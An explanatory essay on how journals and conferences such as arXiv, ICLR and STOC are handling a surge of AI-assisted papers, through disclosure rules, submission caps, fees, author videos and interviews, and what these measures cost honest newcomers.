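Disclosure rules are supposed to help reviewers decide what to examine closely and remind authors that they are responsible for the text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in PNAS, found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals studied had a policy on AI writing by January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1%, declared AI help in the methods or acknowledgements. The share was only 0.01% at the start of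 2023 and had reached 0.43% by the first three months of 2025, when He and Bu estimate that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure.

The true disclosure rate is probably somewhat higher. Many journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references, where He and Bu's count may have missed it, and a few collect it in a cover letter or online form. Some authors who disclosed nothing had also followed the rules. Springer Nature exempted language polishing from disclosure until August 2026, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*. The 40-to-1 ratio is also rough because it divides an estimated share of AI content by a share of papers. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

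He and Bu also found that AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. This is weak evidence that the policies failed, because nearly all of them allow AI writing and so would not be expected to slow it. The study also lacked the dates when journals adopted their policies. Its disclosure figures are more informative. Journals with policies made up 70% of the total and published about two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use. This comparison is crude, since some journals publish far more papers than others, but it gives no sign that a policy makes disclosure more likely.

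Authors have reasons not to disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear stricter scrutiny or doubts about their originality. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) notes that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, although authors find the statements difficult to write and worry about how their AI use will come across. NIH applicants may also risk losing the grant. According to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*, the agency does not consider an application original if AI substantially developed it. An applicant who discloses heavy AI use could therefore give the agency grounds for refusal, while one who doesn't disclose it might never be found out.

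People tend to break rules that are hard to enforce. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM when ICML, a machine learning conference, had forbidden it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction in August 2025, but an editor must still establish that the author used AI.

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has tried to make disclosure routine by suggesting that every 2027 paper include a paragraph on AI methods, even if its authors used none. If every paper has one, authors who admit using AI stand out less. However, reviewers who know that an LLM drafted a proof still don't know whether anyone checked it. It would help them more if authors said which steps they had verified and how.

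### Limits on submissions

A submission limit is meant to protect reviewers' time and encourage people to send only their best work. Submissions still rose at three organizations that introduced a limit in 2026.

| Gate and limit | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| arXiv: two papers per author per month | About 40,000 in September 2026 | 42,152 in October 2026 |
| ICLR 2027: 20 papers per author | 19,525 for ICLR 2026 | About 60,000 |
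| STOC 2027: five papers per author | About 800 in each of the two previous editions | 1,665 |

arXiv's cap took effect on October 1, as the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports. The September figure comes from Antipov (2026) and the October figure, a record, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026), which is growth of about 3% a month. That rate, plus the extra day in October, would have taken the total to about 42,500. So the cap made little visible difference in its first month, though one month is a short test and the September figure is rounded.

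The ICLR total comes from a social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026), and STOC's organisers give the same round figure. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 papers the year before, so the cap could not have removed many papers. It was mainly meant to stop people from flooding the conference. Much of the recent growth in machine learning has come from papers with no author qualified to review, and a cap on papers per person doesn't limit how many people submit.

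ICLR therefore added a tighter rule for this group, which allows each author only one paper on which no author has published at a major machine-learning venue. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of the others. Submissions to ICLR 2027 still roughly tripled, though there might have been more without the two limits.

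STOC's organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list on STOC's website shows 1,665 and names every author, so anyone could count how many authors reached the limit of five. If hardly any did, the cap can't have prevented many submissions.

Even a cap that reduces volume doesn't make the remaining papers more accurate. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions, of which 4,000 are flawed, and a cap removes 1,000. If the organisers choose those at random, as ICLR does when authors are still over the limit, about 200 of them will be flawed, and the flawed share of the rest will stay at 20%. If authors instead withdraw their weakest papers and 400 of the 1,000 are flawed, the share will fall to about 19%. Reviewers will also have 5% fewer papers to read, but they will catch more errors only if they use the saved time for checking.

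ICLR also tries to increase its checking capacity. Anyone who is an author on three or more papers must review at least six, and those who don't finish can lose their own submissions. But the minimum stays at six even for someone with 20 papers, which need about 80 reviews at the 2026 rate of about four per paper. Co-authors may supply some of the rest. The rule also doesn't ensure that reluctant reviewers test anything in the papers they review.

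Since September 25, 2025, the NIH has limited each principal investigator to six applications a year, including new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Figures on application volume since then are hard to find, and 2026 is the first full year under the cap. The cap's effect on total applications depends on how many investigators used to submit more than six a year.

Some rules target a type of paper instead of a person. ICML counts an author's other submissions as prior work, so several small variations on one idea look less original. arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because it considered so many of them LLM-generated. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that reviews were more likely than other papers to be LLM-generated, but that only about one in seven LLM-generated papers was a review. A ban on reviews would therefore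 leave most LLM-generated papers unaffected, and it could halve the number of papers in one subfield, Computers and Society.

Having no submission limits can also be unfair. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a paper unread because it was getting more submissions than it could review. A published cap at least lets authors choose which of their papers to send.

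### Fees and deposits

A submission fee discourages authors from submitting papers that have little chance of acceptance, but still lets them submit several good ones. If acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author, a paper with a 5% chance has an expected value of $50 and one with a 30% chance $300, so a $100 fee would discourage only the weaker paper. But this works only if the review process already gives weaker papers a lower chance of acceptance. If polish gives a flawed paper the same 30% chance as a sound one, the fee discourages neither. The fee in Achim's model avoids this problem by rising with the scope of the submission, which makes it more expensive for weak researchers to imitate strong ones.

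A submitter who pays a deposit gets it back unless someone confirms a serious fault, such as a fabricated reference. Because the penalty is paid in advance, it also affects people who have no reputation to lose. If a journal wrongly kept 1% of honest authors' $100 deposits, those authors would lose an average of $1 per submission, plus the use of the money until it was refunded. But $100 is trivial for a large company and may be prohibitive for a student in a poor country. Waivers would help, but careless submitters could ask for them too.

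The case for charging rests mostly on such models. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but never tried it. A conference could test deposits by requiring them from a random half of its authors, then checking the same number of papers from each group for errors.

### Videos, interviews and oral defence

STOC now also tests whether authors understand their work. Its guide for authors requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the technical difficulties. AI may help with the slides and editing, but a visible human author must give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

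The video is partly a demand on authors' time that they can't hand over to an LLM. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts describes spending half a week on a good one, although STOC doesn't ask for polish. Reviewing the videos would also take the committee a lot of time. Watching all 1,665 once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of its 99 members.

A live interview is harder to prepare for than a recording because the author doesn't know the questions in advance. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, reported on one such test in September 2026. An editor-in-chief invited authors from ten submissions headed for rejection to discuss their papers, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about them. This shows the problem is real, but the editor had already picked these papers out as poor. The test therefore can't show how many authors with sound papers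 would also fail, or how many flawed papers that look good an interview would catch.

Understanding is also different from correctness. An author can explain a flawed proof clearly and confidently, especially after finding it convincing enough to submit. A correct result may also come from someone who can't explain it. Nobody could talk an audience through all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet several independent checkers accepted it. STOC wants the videos mainly to ensure that speakers can answer questions at the conference, and the videos are better suited to that than to finding errors.

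Questions about a specific claim are better at exposing errors. An examiner could ask why the researchers excluded certain patients, or which experiment supports the number in the abstract. A judge could ask a lawyer what a cited case decided and on what facts. A wrong or evasive answer would show them where to look, but someone would still have to check the data or read the case. Examiners and judges with limited time might reserve such questions for a random sample of submissions and any that already look doubtful.

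### Costs for honest submitters

Much of the burden of these rules falls on newcomers. Since January 2026, anyone posting to a section of arXiv for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established author in the field (Library Learning Space, 2026). An email address at a reputable institution used to be enough. Someone without contacts may struggle to find an endorser, however good the paper. At ICLR, a newcomer with two sound papers can get around the one-paper limit by adding a qualified co-author. ICLR acknowledges that this creates a market for "gift authorships", in which established researchers lend their names to work they didn't do.

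Giving established researchers more control over reviewing could also disadvantage newcomers in subtler ways. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a growing conference with rules like ICLR's, where only people with accepted papers could review. Newcomers were as able as established researchers on average. When everyone reviewed honestly, the acceptance rate for established researchers' papers was 0.9 percentage points higher than for newcomers' papers. The gap grew to 2.7 points when reviewers could mark down rivals and favour allies. These figures depend on assumptions about how often reviewers would cheat, and the gap was smaller in simulations of larger surges.

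Caps also affect honest people who write a lot. ICLR's organisers find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they chose a generous limit because junior researchers can't always control which papers the head of a large group joins. They also accept that the limits may hurt junior researchers resubmitting good papers after poor reviews. arXiv's limit of two submissions a month is tighter for someone who finishes several projects at once, though for most people it means only a delay.

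Blake notes that AI detectors often mistake the formal prose of people writing in a second language for machine text, which could lead to a false accusation or tempt them to make clear writing worse. The US Office of Research Integrity advised in August 2026 that a detector's result should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct. Videos and interviews may also disadvantage second-language authors, since a reviewer can mistake hesitant English for poor understanding. Allowing written answers, or an interview in the author's own language, would reduce this problem, but would also give a careless author more chance to use an LLM.
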